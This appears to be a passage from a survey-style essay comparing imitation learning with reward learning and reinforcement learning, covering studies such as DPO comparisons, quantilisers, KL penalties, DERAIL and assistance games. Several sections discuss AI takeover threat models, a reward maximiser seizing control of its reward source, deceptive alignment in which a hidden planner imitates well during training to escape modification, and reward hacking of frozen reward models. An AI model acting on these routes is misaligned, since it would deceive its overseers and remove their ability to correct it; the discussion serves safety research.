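Further imitation made the model worse in every row of the table. The rules "count a king as the prompt says" and "count a king as 10" fit all the recorded games equally well, and the imitating model learned the second. This looks like the ambiguity that misled the clone with the dashboard light. But it can't explain the advantage of reinforcement learning, because both rules also earned the same reward in training, so the reward didn't show which was right either.

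Practice at revising its answers may have taught the model something that still helped when the rule changed. After each attempt, a checking program told the model whether its answer was valid, and the model could try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt in the card game, reinforcement learning raised the score under the new rule by 0.48 points. With ten attempts and the same amount of computing, it raised the score by 5.99 points, although some of that gain probably comes from having more attempts during the test.

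I'm wary of treating the paper's title as a general law. The fine-tuning data contained a single rule, and Chu and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a wide variety of instructions improved performance on tasks the model hadn't seen. The gains from reinforcement learning on the card rules are also small, 3 to 3.5 points. More importantly, the reward came from a program that checks arithmetic or directions. That reward can't be wrong in the way a reward fitted to human ratings can, and the thumbs-up signal at OpenAI shows what may happen when the reward is wrong.

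Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning depended on imitation. When they skipped the fine-tuning, every run on the card game failed. The base model wrote long, rambling replies from which the program couldn't extract an answer, so there was nothing to reward. They note that other researchers managed without fine-tuning when using a different base model. When Chu and colleagues started from a model with far too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could no longer restore its performance under the new rule.

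This fits the common view that example answers mainly teach a model a format, while the model draws on abilities it already has. Chu and colleagues describe LIMA, a well-known study of fine-tuning, as showing this. The slow learning of new facts in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments is also consistent with this view. A model trained on a more capable model's answers should therefore pick up the stronger model's manner more easily than its knowledge.

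### Why does a reward model help at all?

The checking program in the card game applied the rules of arithmetic, so it could add information to training. It is less clear what a reward model fitted to human comparisons adds, because it contains no information that wasn't already in the comparisons, and the answers that the policy writes during training contain no new human judgements. A developer could skip the reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly.

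Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, the two approaches produce the same policy. Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, and raters prefer A in 80% of comparisons.

- With a reward model: the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward ln 4 = 1.386 higher than B. With the usual bonus for randomising, the best policy for that reward picks A 80% of the time.
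- Without one: treat the log probability of each answer as its reward, and fit the policy to the comparisons. The fit is best when ln(P(A)/P(B)) = 1.386, which again means picking A 80% of the time.

The proof assumes that optimisation is perfect and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards. In practice the routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise text using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons. In the *offline* version, they ran DPO on the human comparisons. In the *online* version, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries of each text from the policy, and ran DPO on the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest.

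With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. The online step also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, even though the reward model was trained on comparisons the policy had already learned from.

They went through the existing explanations one at a time:

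| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it as the whole story |
|---|---|
| Feedback on the policy's own answers is more useful | The reward model supplies that feedback, and it learned from the same old comparisons |
| Online training keeps the policy closer to its starting point | Both versions used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
| Online training is an easier optimisation problem | Nearly tripling the number of online prompts barely helped |
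| Reward models can make use of more varied data | The online step still helped when all the data came from one policy |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They were also better on familiar ones, which still needs explaining |

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging is often simpler than doing. In their maze example, a policy needs the right direction in every square, while a reward needs only one rule to recognise a path that reaches the goal without going through a wall. If simple rules take fewer examples to learn, a modest set of comparisons may be enough to find a good reward but far too few to find a good policy directly.

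Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for the simple reward. In effect, this limits the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, while offline training searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training would give the same result if it were restricted to that smaller set, provided the set and the policies are suitably matched. The only practical way they know to impose the restriction is to learn the reward first.

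This explanation makes a prediction. If judging is no simpler than doing, the online advantage should disappear. They tested it in two ways:

- They asked for two-word summaries, so that writing one was barely harder than judging it. The online step now improved the win rate by about 1 point at most.
- They scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary written by a person. To judge a summary by that standard, a model has to know the reference, and a model that knows the reference can simply copy it. The online step gave no improvement. A further round of offline training did improve the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its ceiling.

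The two-word test is weaker evidence than it seems, because short answers leave little room for one mistake to lead to another and so also remove a possible benefit of training on the model's own text. The word-overlap test doesn't have this problem. Swamy and colleagues also report that much smaller reward models picked out good summaries about as well as large ones, as we'd expect if judging summaries is simple.

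They claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against its rivals. Their experiments cover one main task with fairly small models. Under the hypothesis, the gap should also close with unlimited comparisons, but they saw no sign of this in their data. They suggest that closing the gap for summarising would take far more comparisons than their dataset contains.

### The reward or the learner's own answers?

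Online training adds both a reward model and answers that the policy wrote itself. In the word-overlap result, the gain didn't appear even though the policy wrote its own answers, which suggests that those answers aren't enough to produce it.

Swamy and colleagues also prove a theorem about SPIN, an algorithm that treats each human demonstration as the better answer in a pair and an answer from the model as the worse one. In a simple (linear) version of SPIN, the average update is exactly the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Training pushes down each of the model's answers in proportion to how often the model writes it, and because the model's probabilities have to add up to one, these pushes cancel out. So without a judgement that distinguishes good answers from bad, the model's own answers make no difference on average.

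The policy's own answers are still useful, because a reward model can't change the policy until something searches for answers with a high reward, and sampling from the policy is the usual way to search. In the summarising experiments, the advantage probably comes from the reward model and reaches the policy through the policy's own answers.

On-policy distillation separates the two differently, because it has no reward model. The learner writes an answer, a stronger model computes the probabilities it would have given each next token, and training moves the learner's probabilities towards them. This is close to DAgger, with the stronger model as the expert.

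If on-policy distillation beats ordinary copying of the stronger model's answers, that is evidence that training on its own text helps a model. It wouldn't refute Swamy and colleagues, because the stronger model gives fresh information about every token the learner writes, whereas their reward model could only reuse old comparisons. The benefit may also be smaller than in robotics, where practice teaches the learner to recover from its mistakes. Swamy and colleagues point out that a language model normally can't delete what it has written. It could at best learn to correct itself in the words that follow.

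### Good answers without matching the teacher

A learner that has only demonstrations might still benefit from assuming a simple reward, if such a reward is what matters. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that this is possible in theory. They consider questions with many correct answers, such as a mathematics problem with millions of valid solutions. The learner needs to give only one correct answer, and need not match the teacher's style or how often she gives each answer.

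The usual theory of cloning assumes that the teacher's policy belongs to a manageable set of candidates. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to such a set, and they let the teacher choose freely among correct answers. They show that their assumption is weaker than the usual one when the teacher is always correct.

Fitting by likelihood can then fail badly. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers, of which the true rule accepts 11 and a false rule accepts 10, with only one answer in common. The teacher always gives that one. For each rule, the learner considers the policy that picks uniformly at random among the accepted answers. The teacher's answer has probability 1/10 under the false rule and 1/11 under the true rule, so the learner prefers the false rule however many demonstrations it sees, and its answers are right only 10% of the time.

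A learner that simply repeated the teacher's answer would be right every time here, but repetition is no help with a question it has never seen. Joshi and colleagues' algorithm deals with new questions like this:

1. Give every candidate rule a weight of 1.
2. When a question arrives, give the answer with the most support, counting the weights of all the rules that accept it.
3. Look at the teacher's answer. Discard every rule that rejects it.
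4. Double the weight of every rule that accepts the teacher's answer but rejects the learner's. Leave the other weights alone, and go on to the next question.

Nobody tells the learner whether its answer was correct. Yet if the teacher is always correct, the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes with N candidate rules. The learner's answer had the most support, so step 4 never adds more weight than step 3 removes, and the total never rises above N. The true rule's weight doubles with each mistake, so after M mistakes it is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed N. With 1,000 candidate rules, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes, and with a million at most 19. If the learner instead took a majority vote among the rules that still fit, the number of mistakes could grow in proportion to N.

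The doubling in step 4 is a little surprising, because it strengthens rules under which the learner was wrong, even though the learner may well have been right. It protects against the possibility that the learner has been making mistakes, since the rules that would have exposed them gain influence quickly.

Joshi and colleagues extend the result to graded rewards and to teachers who are sometimes wrong, though the learner then needs more demonstrations. The guarantee doesn't depend on how many correct answers each question has. It ensures only that the learner will do nearly as well as the teacher, so it gives no reason to expect the learner to do better.

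The algorithm uses no human comparisons and no ratings of the learner's own answers, so its advantage over likelihood fitting comes entirely from modeling what makes an answer correct. This supports Swamy and colleagues' emphasis on the reward. But the algorithm must keep a weight for every candidate rule and find the best-supported answer among all possible texts. Nobody can do either exactly for a language model with billions of parameters, and finding the best-supported answer is the same hard search that developers now use reinforcement learning for.

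## Which kind of failure is more dangerous

A delivery robot trained by imitation usually gets stuck when it strays from the pavement. A reward-maximising robot that hoards its first parcel for ever, or leaves every delivery in the flower bed, does so skilfully. These cases suggest that imitators generally fail through incompetence, while reward maximisers competently pursue the wrong goal. Competent failures should worry us more, because a system that is good at reaching its goal is also good at getting round obstacles, which may include the people trying to correct it.

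In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) give the extreme version of this worry. To make high reward nearly certain for a long time, a system needs control over anything that could interrupt the reward, including people. If the robot's reward comes from ratings on the shopkeeper's phone, it could secure more reward by taking the phone than by delivering parcels. The argument assumes that the system is capable enough to work this out and has some way to gain that control.

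The rule has exceptions in both directions. The CoinRun agent ran skilfully past the coin although its reward was correct, and some of the policies that McKinney and colleagues retrained on a frozen reward were merely bad at the task. An imitator copies skill along with everything else, so a good imitator of a skilled burglar will also be skilled at burglary. An incompetent imitator can also kill people if it is driving a lorry. But as systems improve, an imitator should make fewer errors of its own, while a maximiser gets better at finding the errors in its reward. The dispute is therefore mostly about very capable systems.

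### Would a good imitator ever be catastrophic?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced AI that imitates humans very probably wouldn't gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few who had it would accept extinction. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, so it is very unlikely to do both.

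One weakness of this argument is that nobody has recordings of a person with total power, so the data provide little evidence of what a faithful imitator would do with it. But the imitator would first have to gain that power, which no human has done. The argument also leaves out smaller disasters, such as the fraud that a faithful imitator of a fraudster would commit.

Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments for the opposite view, most of them from blog posts and essays. They can answer three of them fairly briefly:

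- *Cartesian demon* (Christiano, 2016). A predictor that considers many explanations of its data may take seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data, and will slip in a well-timed "mistake" to take control of our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would first have to pick our world from all the worlds worth exploiting. An explanation that picks from those worlds directly, without the beings, is simpler.
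- *Character destiny* (Branwen, 2022). An imitator of human text comes to treat its own past words as the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues the story. They reply that it would be imitating a human author, who can describe a takeover in a story but can't write a plan that works in reality.
- *Rational subroutine* (Yudkowsky, 2023). An imitator that can simulate human planning must contain a planner, which might take control to achieve its ends. They reply that the simulated plan is only a result inside the calculation, and nothing carries it out.

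The *attention director* argument, which has been traced to a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, is harder to dismiss. Predicting well requires choosing which calculations to run, so a capable imitator might contain a part that makes those choices with accuracy as its goal. More computers would improve accuracy, so that part would have a reason to seize them.

Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no grounds for connecting its choices with events outside. Its choices have only ever affected the calculation in progress, so a model in which their effects end with the calculation explains everything so far. That model is also simpler than one in which the effects continue through the hardware into the world. Even detailed knowledge of the Earth wouldn't supply the connection. The reply assumes that the system is trained to get each prediction right separately, as in ordinary cloning. If training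 rewarded accuracy over a long series of predictions, and early outputs affected what came later, the system could learn that its choices have outside effects.

### Copying a planner

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), Krueger argues that a flexible model that imitates human decisions well should learn something like the person's planning process, because those decisions come partly from planning. It probably won't learn the process exactly, so it might become a planner whose aims differ from the person's, which could be dangerous. His example is a person who plans over a limited number of steps and an AI that infers the same process without the limit.

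Suppose the shopkeeper can either deliver 20 parcels today or spend the day driving a rival out of business, which would bring her one extra parcel on every later day. If she plans a week at a time, she would lose 20 parcels and gain 6 by attacking the rival, so she delivers. A planner that counts a whole year would gain 364, so it attacks. On streets with no rival, both make the same deliveries, so an observer couldn't distinguish them using recordings from those streets.

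Cohen and Hutter respond to a closely related argument, the *simplicity of optimality*, which holds that "do X as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "do X as a person would". They point out that a predictor has to fit all its data, and that a model that acts like a person in most contexts and like a perfect planner in a few is more complex than one that acts like a person throughout. Nobody could collect a dataset of only perfectly planned actions either, because people can't recognise them. A planner with no limits would also behave noticeably unlike a person in every context, since it would try to take over the world just to make sure of the next delivery. If a small change to the model would fit the data better, an advanced learner will probably make that change.

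A few recorded days on which the shopkeeper left a rival alone would be strong evidence against the year-long planner. The reply is weaker when the planner is only slightly wrong. A planner that counts 22 days differs from her only over projects that take between 6 and 21 parcels for each daily parcel they bring in, and her recordings may contain few of those. But this planner also behaves much more like her, and Krueger grants that mistakes in imitation may be relatively harmless. He adds that designers could restrict the model to keep it from planning, and says he is quite uncertain how much the problem matters.

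*Deceptive alignment* is the most worrying of the six because tests on recordings wouldn't detect it. Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019, with examples from reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, a network might contain a planner with its own goal. The planner would imitate people well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursue its goal after release.

Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, to form this plan, the planner would have to represent itself as something that survives the next training update and later acts in the world, and predicting human actions doesn't require that. Second, even if it formed the plan, it couldn't protect itself from further training. Because the network's outputs match what people do, some part of the network must work out what a person would do. The hidden planner only approves the result during training, which takes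 no skill. Each update also adjusts the planner's parameters, and will tend to repurpose them for prediction. They compare this to a network that has learned to identify both pictures and music, which gradually loses its ability to identify music if training continues with pictures alone.

They don't claim that the argument is conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network is built. Their point about self-representation also looks weaker for language models, because their training text includes descriptions of how developers train and release language models, though a network would still have to apply those descriptions to itself.

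### Staying faithful, and being useful

All of these replies depend on the imitator staying faithful in new situations and over long periods. Rare departures add up over a long run, as they did on the robot's 100-step route. But most of them would be nothing like a takeover, which requires a long series of skilful steps that random mistakes tend to ruin. This is the best reason to think the rule about incompetence holds.

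Human learning is more awkward for the argument from imitation. Somebody who works on a problem for a year acquires skills and opinions that a frozen clone of her can't acquire. If another process, such as reinforcement learning, supplies them, the argument no longer applies to the system.

People may also want AI systems to have abilities that no human has. According to *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, imitating human reasoning can basically make thinking faster but not better. Imitators can also fall short of the human level, as Christiano's block-stacking robot did. These limits are one reason to add reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter conclude that regulators can safely treat imitation learners differently from long-term planners, but this doesn't settle how to treat a chatbot trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning.

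### Quantilisers

One way to combine the two is to maximise only among things a person might plausibly do. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method for this, the *quantiliser*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. It works like this:

1. Start from a base distribution D(a), for instance the probability that a person would take each action a.
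2. Rank the actions by learned reward.
3. Keep the best fraction q of the distribution, and pick at random from it in the original proportions.

With q = 0.1, the quantiliser picks from the best tenth of human-like actions. With q = 1 it is a pure imitator, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions a person might take.

The safety guarantee takes only a few lines. Step 3 discards some actions and divides the probabilities of the others by q, so the new probability Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. (An action on the borderline gets less than that.) Now let c(a) be any harm that the learned reward misses, with c(a) at least zero. Then

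expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = (1/q) × the expected harm from imitating the person.

A 0.1-quantiliser therefore does at most ten times as much hidden harm, on average, as the person would. Nobody needs to know what the harm is. For the robot with three places to leave a parcel, whose learned reward slightly overrates the flower bed, the method gives:

| q | Porch | Gate | Flower bed | True quality |
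|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 or less | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

No other rule with the same guarantee earns more learned reward. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the guarantee would fail. Within that limit, a rule earns the most learned reward by making the top-ranked actions 1/q times as likely and never choosing the rest.

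A quantiliser protects against rare disasters better than a limit on KL divergence does, because it caps how much more likely any action can become. A 0.01-quantiliser stays within about 4.6 nats of the base distribution and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to at most one in 10,000. As an earlier section showed, a policy with a KL budget of 5 nats could take that action 41% of the time.

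However, the guarantee covers harms but not hidden benefits. Suppose a person uses methods A and B equally often, and A has an unnoticed benefit of 1,000 while B does unnoticed harm of 1,000. Her average hidden effect is zero. If the learned reward slightly favours B, a 0.5-quantiliser always uses B and loses 1,000 every time. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves that when hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits are not, either imitation or maximisation offers a better guarantee than a quantiliser. Quantilisers have the best guarantee when hidden benefits are limited and harms are not.

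MIRI also mentions that quantilisers do badly at repeated decisions. A robot that picks from the best tenth of actions at each of ten steps can make a harmful sequence ten billion times as likely. Applying the rule once to whole ten-step plans keeps the factor at 10, but this is only about 1.26 per step, which leaves little room for improvement.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In Hopper, for example, the reward was for leaning forward, but the real aim was to travel without falling over. Each quantiliser was trained to imitate the human demonstrations that scored highest on the misleading reward. The maximisers exploited the reward in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilisers. Compared with plain imitation, the strictest quantiliser (q = 0.01) did substantially better in Hopper, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car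 and Video Pinball. Video Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee, so the theory was a poor guide to where the method would help.

For a more powerful system, the obvious procedure of sampling many actions and ranking them requires more and more computation as q shrinks, because finding a one-in-a-million action takes about a million samples. According to a reply in Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

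### A penalty for leaving a learned imitator

When developers restrain a language model with a KL penalty, the reference policy is itself an imitator trained to predict human text. Cohen and colleagues argue that this makes the penalty much weaker than it would be if people were the reference.

The problem starts with the imitator's uncertainty about new situations. If the shopkeeper would never drive the robot into the canal, any policy that might do so has an infinite KL divergence from hers. But an imitator with limited data can't be sure that she never would, so it may give driving into the canal a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that drives into the canal every time then has a KL divergence from the imitator of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

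Their main theorem applies this to an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person acts and halves the initial weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its program. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about the person.
2. Build a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, such as the first delivery of 2030, and pursues nearly the highest possible reward from then on.
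3. The twin's program needs Δ extra bits to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy. Its weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
4. Every recording made before the event fits both equally well, so more recordings don't change this ratio.
5. A policy that pursues the reward after the event therefore costs roughly Δ × ln 2 nats at most, and it pays this cost only once.

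If Δ is 200 bits, an imitator acting alone would pursue the reward with a probability that could be lower than one in 10^60. A maximiser needs about 139 nats of divergence from the imitator to pursue it every time. With an allowance of 0.1 nats per word, it could reach that total within 1,400 words. An imitator can therefore be safe alone but a poor restraint on a maximiser, which is why Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per word.

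More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. As data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest such event provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Similarly, self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and a policy built on another copy played the teacher. The policy earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. The policy's KL budget for the whole conversation was fixed at either 10 or 20 nats.

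When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from the original model, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, and more replies fit into the conversation when both sides were silent. The first few silences used up much of the allowed divergence, and continuing to be silent added almost none. Even with 10 nats, the policy shifted substantially towards silence. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 85% with the 10-nat policy.

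A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 pattern certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the policy was probably further from human behaviour than its KL score suggested. The experiment supports the claim that a maximiser can, with little KL divergence, redirect an imitator to simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. As they acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show that behaviour is simple because it earns the most reward, which the theorem also needs. The evidence comes from only six trained policies on one task, and excludes a seventh that had learned too little.

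One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Say three models of the shopkeeper put the pavement at 80%, 75% and 90%, and the flower bed at 20%, 25% and 10%. The imitator gives 75% to the pavement and 10% to the flower bed. The remaining 15% is the probability that it asks the shopkeeper what to do.

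If one of the models is exactly right, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the shopkeeper would. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to her, and the penalty for anything she would never do is infinite. Cohen and colleagues sum up the difference as a change from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had earlier proved that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero over time.

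Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of the pessimistic imitator, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiments on it. A group of separately trained networks could stand in for the plausible models. But where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this without a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. If all the networks wrongly gave the canal some probability, the pessimistic imitator would too.

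## Choosing an algorithm from a diagnosis

Quantilisers and penalties limit the damage from a bad reward, but a designer can sometimes avoid that damage by choosing a method that suits the difficulty. Designers can learn which methods work for which difficulties by testing them on tasks that each contain a single difficulty.

Freire and colleagues built the DERAIL suite for this purpose in 2020. They compare its tasks to unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on a single part of a program. Besides RiskyPath, the gamble with a state worth −100, the suite includes:

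- *EarlyTerm*: the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state and end the episode. In one version every step earns 1 point, so it should carry on. In the other every step costs 1 point, so it should stop.
- *Branching*: the agent makes ten two-way choices in a row and earns a reward only if all ten are right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 1,024 attempts.
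- *InitShift*: the expert starts at the top of a small tree and goes right twice, to a leaf worth 2. The learner starts one step down on the left, where going left earns 1 and going right loses 1.
- *Parabola*: the agent moves forward at constant speed and adjusts its height to follow a curve.
- *Sort*: the agent swaps the members of a list of four random numbers until they are in order.

Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm 15 times on each task it could handle. The table leaves out some variants.

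| Task | Did badly | Did well |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Maximum entropy IRL, which scores whole trajectories | Maximum causal entropy IRL |
| EarlyTerm | Every implementation of GAIL, in one version of the task | The same implementations, in the other version |
| Branching | Learning from comparisons | Most methods that learn from demonstrations |
| InitShift | Every method that learns from demonstrations | Learning from comparisons |
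| Parabola | Cloning, and one implementation of GAIL | Most other methods |
| Sort | Cloning | Most other methods, though below the expert's level |

Cloning tended to do either very well or very badly. It was close to random on Parabola and Sort, yet it matched the expert at finding a goal in a large grid and at telling which half of a list of 50 numbers had the larger sum. Most other methods did worse than the expert on the list task. Freire and colleagues conjecture that cloning generalises less well to new states because reward learners are biased towards goal-directed behaviour. That can't be the whole explanation, since cloning did well in the grid, where most states were also new to it. In Parabola, the expert starts on the curve and has no reason to leave it, so its demonstrations probably never show how to get back.

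InitShift shows that more data may help little if it is the wrong kind. The learners had 500,000 steps of perfect demonstrations, but none began where the learners had to start. The expert always went right in these demonstrations, so the learners that learned a reward for actions came to value going right and did worse than random. Learners trained on comparisons solved the task easily because the comparisons covered their own attempts.

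Branching has the opposite problem. The learner rarely reaches the states worth judging. When it does reach a good state, the reward model has never seen that state and gives it an arbitrary score, probably lower than the score of a familiar, mediocre one. The policy then learns to avoid the good state, so nobody compares it with anything. When Freire and colleagues made 10% of the actions random while collecting clips, returns were similar or substantially higher on every task. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states also helped on Branching but did poorly on Parabola and the large grid, perhaps because the agent explored too much.

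In the EarlyTerm tests, two implementations of GAIL favoured long episodes regardless of the task, and a third favoured short ones. Someone who tested only one implementation on one version of the task could have concluded that GAIL had learned the goal perfectly, or that it had learned nothing. It is therefore worth running a few such tests to check the software before blaming the data or the model of the human.

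DERAIL covers only some of the difficulties in this taxonomy. Its demonstrations came from optimal policies and its comparisons from the true reward, so it doesn't test how methods handle unskilled teachers or careless raters. Freire and colleagues also used mostly default settings, which may partly explain a low score. Success on such small tasks is weak evidence that a method will work on a real robot, but a failure like the one on InitShift would probably recur there, because the data would still lack the information the method needs.

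### When there are many tasks

The number of tasks matters too. Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, compare two learners that face many tasks with the same states, actions and dynamics but different rewards. The imitator sees expert demonstrations of each task. The planner explores on its own, learns the dynamics, and then plans for whatever reward it is given. If there are |C| tasks and the tolerated loss is ε, the number of episodes they need is, ignoring constants and logarithms,

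- planning: at most H⁵|S|²|A| / ε², however many tasks there are
- imitation: at least H|S||C| / ε in the worst case

where H is the horizon, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. An explored street helps the planner with every later delivery, while a demonstration only shows what to do for one task. The planner's figure is the lower one once

|C| ≥ H⁴|S||A| / ε.

For a robot with 10 locations, 4 actions, a horizon of 4 steps and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the threshold is about 100,000 tasks. Doubling the horizon multiplies it by 16. Zhang and colleagues say that imitation is the better choice below the threshold, as it usually is for a single task. Their bounds don't prove this, because a good planner may need far fewer episodes than the upper bound allows.

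The planner's advantage also depends on knowing the reward for each new task. Zhang and colleagues show that if the planner had to learn every reward separately, it would face the same lower bound as the imitator. Giving the imitator the dynamics would not eliminate the planner's advantage, because the dynamics are trivial in their worst case. The theorem therefore measures the benefit of being able to recognise success on a task nobody has demonstrated.

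In their robot system, a video model predicts what each candidate action would do, and a vision-language model acts as the judge, picking the best predicted outcome. The theorem assumes that the judge is always right, but a real judge makes mistakes, and a wider search is more likely to turn up an action that it overrates.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Demonstrations solved Branching and comparisons solved InitShift, so it makes sense to combine them. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, did so on nine games:

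1. Train a policy to imitate recorded expert games.
2. Have an annotator compare short clips of its play, and fit a reward model to the answers.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on that reward, and keep adding comparisons of its latest play.

Agents trained on demonstrations and about 1,000 comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and played better than humans in Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations mattered most in games that need long exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where comparisons alone produced no progress. In Q\*bert, demonstrations with 1,100 comparisons did better than 6,800 comparisons alone. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

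The combination also inherits weaknesses from both methods. In Enduro, where the expert played relatively badly, starting from demonstrations hurt performance. In Breakout, automatically labelling the expert's clips as better than the agent's lowered the score, because the expert didn't know the best strategy.

Most of the comparisons came from a program that read the game's true score. Comparisons from human annotators led to clearly worse results in three games and better results in only one. One reason for the worse results was probably the confusion of means with ends, a problem for which Marklund and colleagues cite this study.

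The third step also protects against overoptimisation. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a successful reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent found loopholes in three Atari games, and its true score collapsed while the learned reward climbed. When they collected fresh comparisons throughout training, they saw temporary drops but no persistent exploitation. This agrees with McKinney and colleagues' results on reused rewards. However, a person can spot a loophole more easily in an Atari game than in a long legal document.

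### Staying uncertain and asking

Both approaches so far learn a policy or a reward before acting on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defined a game, now called an *assistance game*, in which the machine keeps learning about the person's reward while it works with her. Both players earn that reward, so she has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn.

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the flower-bed penalty is 5 or 0. The pavement is worth 6 either way, and the short cut is worth 3 or 8, which averages 5.5, so without further information the robot should take the pavement. If it asks first, it gets 6 when she minds about the flowers and 8 when she doesn't, an average of 7. Asking adds 1 point on average, so the robot should ask as long as interrupting her takes away less than that. If it were already 90% sure that she minds, asking would add only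 0.2 points.

Uncertainty is useful here only because the robot can reduce it by learning more. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a robot with no further chance to learn should maximise the average of the rewards it considers possible. Such a robot behaves like an ordinary reward learner that has settled on that average.

The paper also shows that a good teacher shouldn't always demonstrate the best action. In its example, a person makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51, making two staples would earn her 1.02, but the robot would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. Making one of each would earn her 1.00, but the robot would then make 50 of each, worth 50. A learner that assumes every demonstration is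 optimal has the wrong behavioural model for a person who is teaching.

The optimal pair of strategies assumes that the person and the robot have agreed in advance how to interpret each other, which the paper calls clearly infeasible in reality. The designer instead has to supply a model of the person, and a bad one can do harm. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which option was best, and found that an assistant that ignored their learning could leave them worse off than no assistant.

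Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a much larger problem in *AssistanceZero*. An assistant helps somebody build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ designs. Their algorithm learns to predict both the plan and the person's next moves, then searches for helpful actions. To train it, they needed a simulated builder, and the obvious candidates failed. Builders trained to maximise reward predicted real people's moves badly and finished all or nearly all of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. Clones predicted moves well, but their errors accumulated and the best finished only 41%. A clone combined with planning predicted moves nearly as well and finished 75%.

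With that simulated builder, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3% and saved the builder four actions. Real participants rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. The comparison puts imitation at a disadvantage because the human helper was recorded for only nine sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare against full RLHF, partly because it is hard for a rater to judge a single move, such as a step to the left.

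Language assistants must also choose between asking and acting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with a list of guesses about what the user wants. It simulates the answers to a possible question, estimates how much they would improve its actions, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked.

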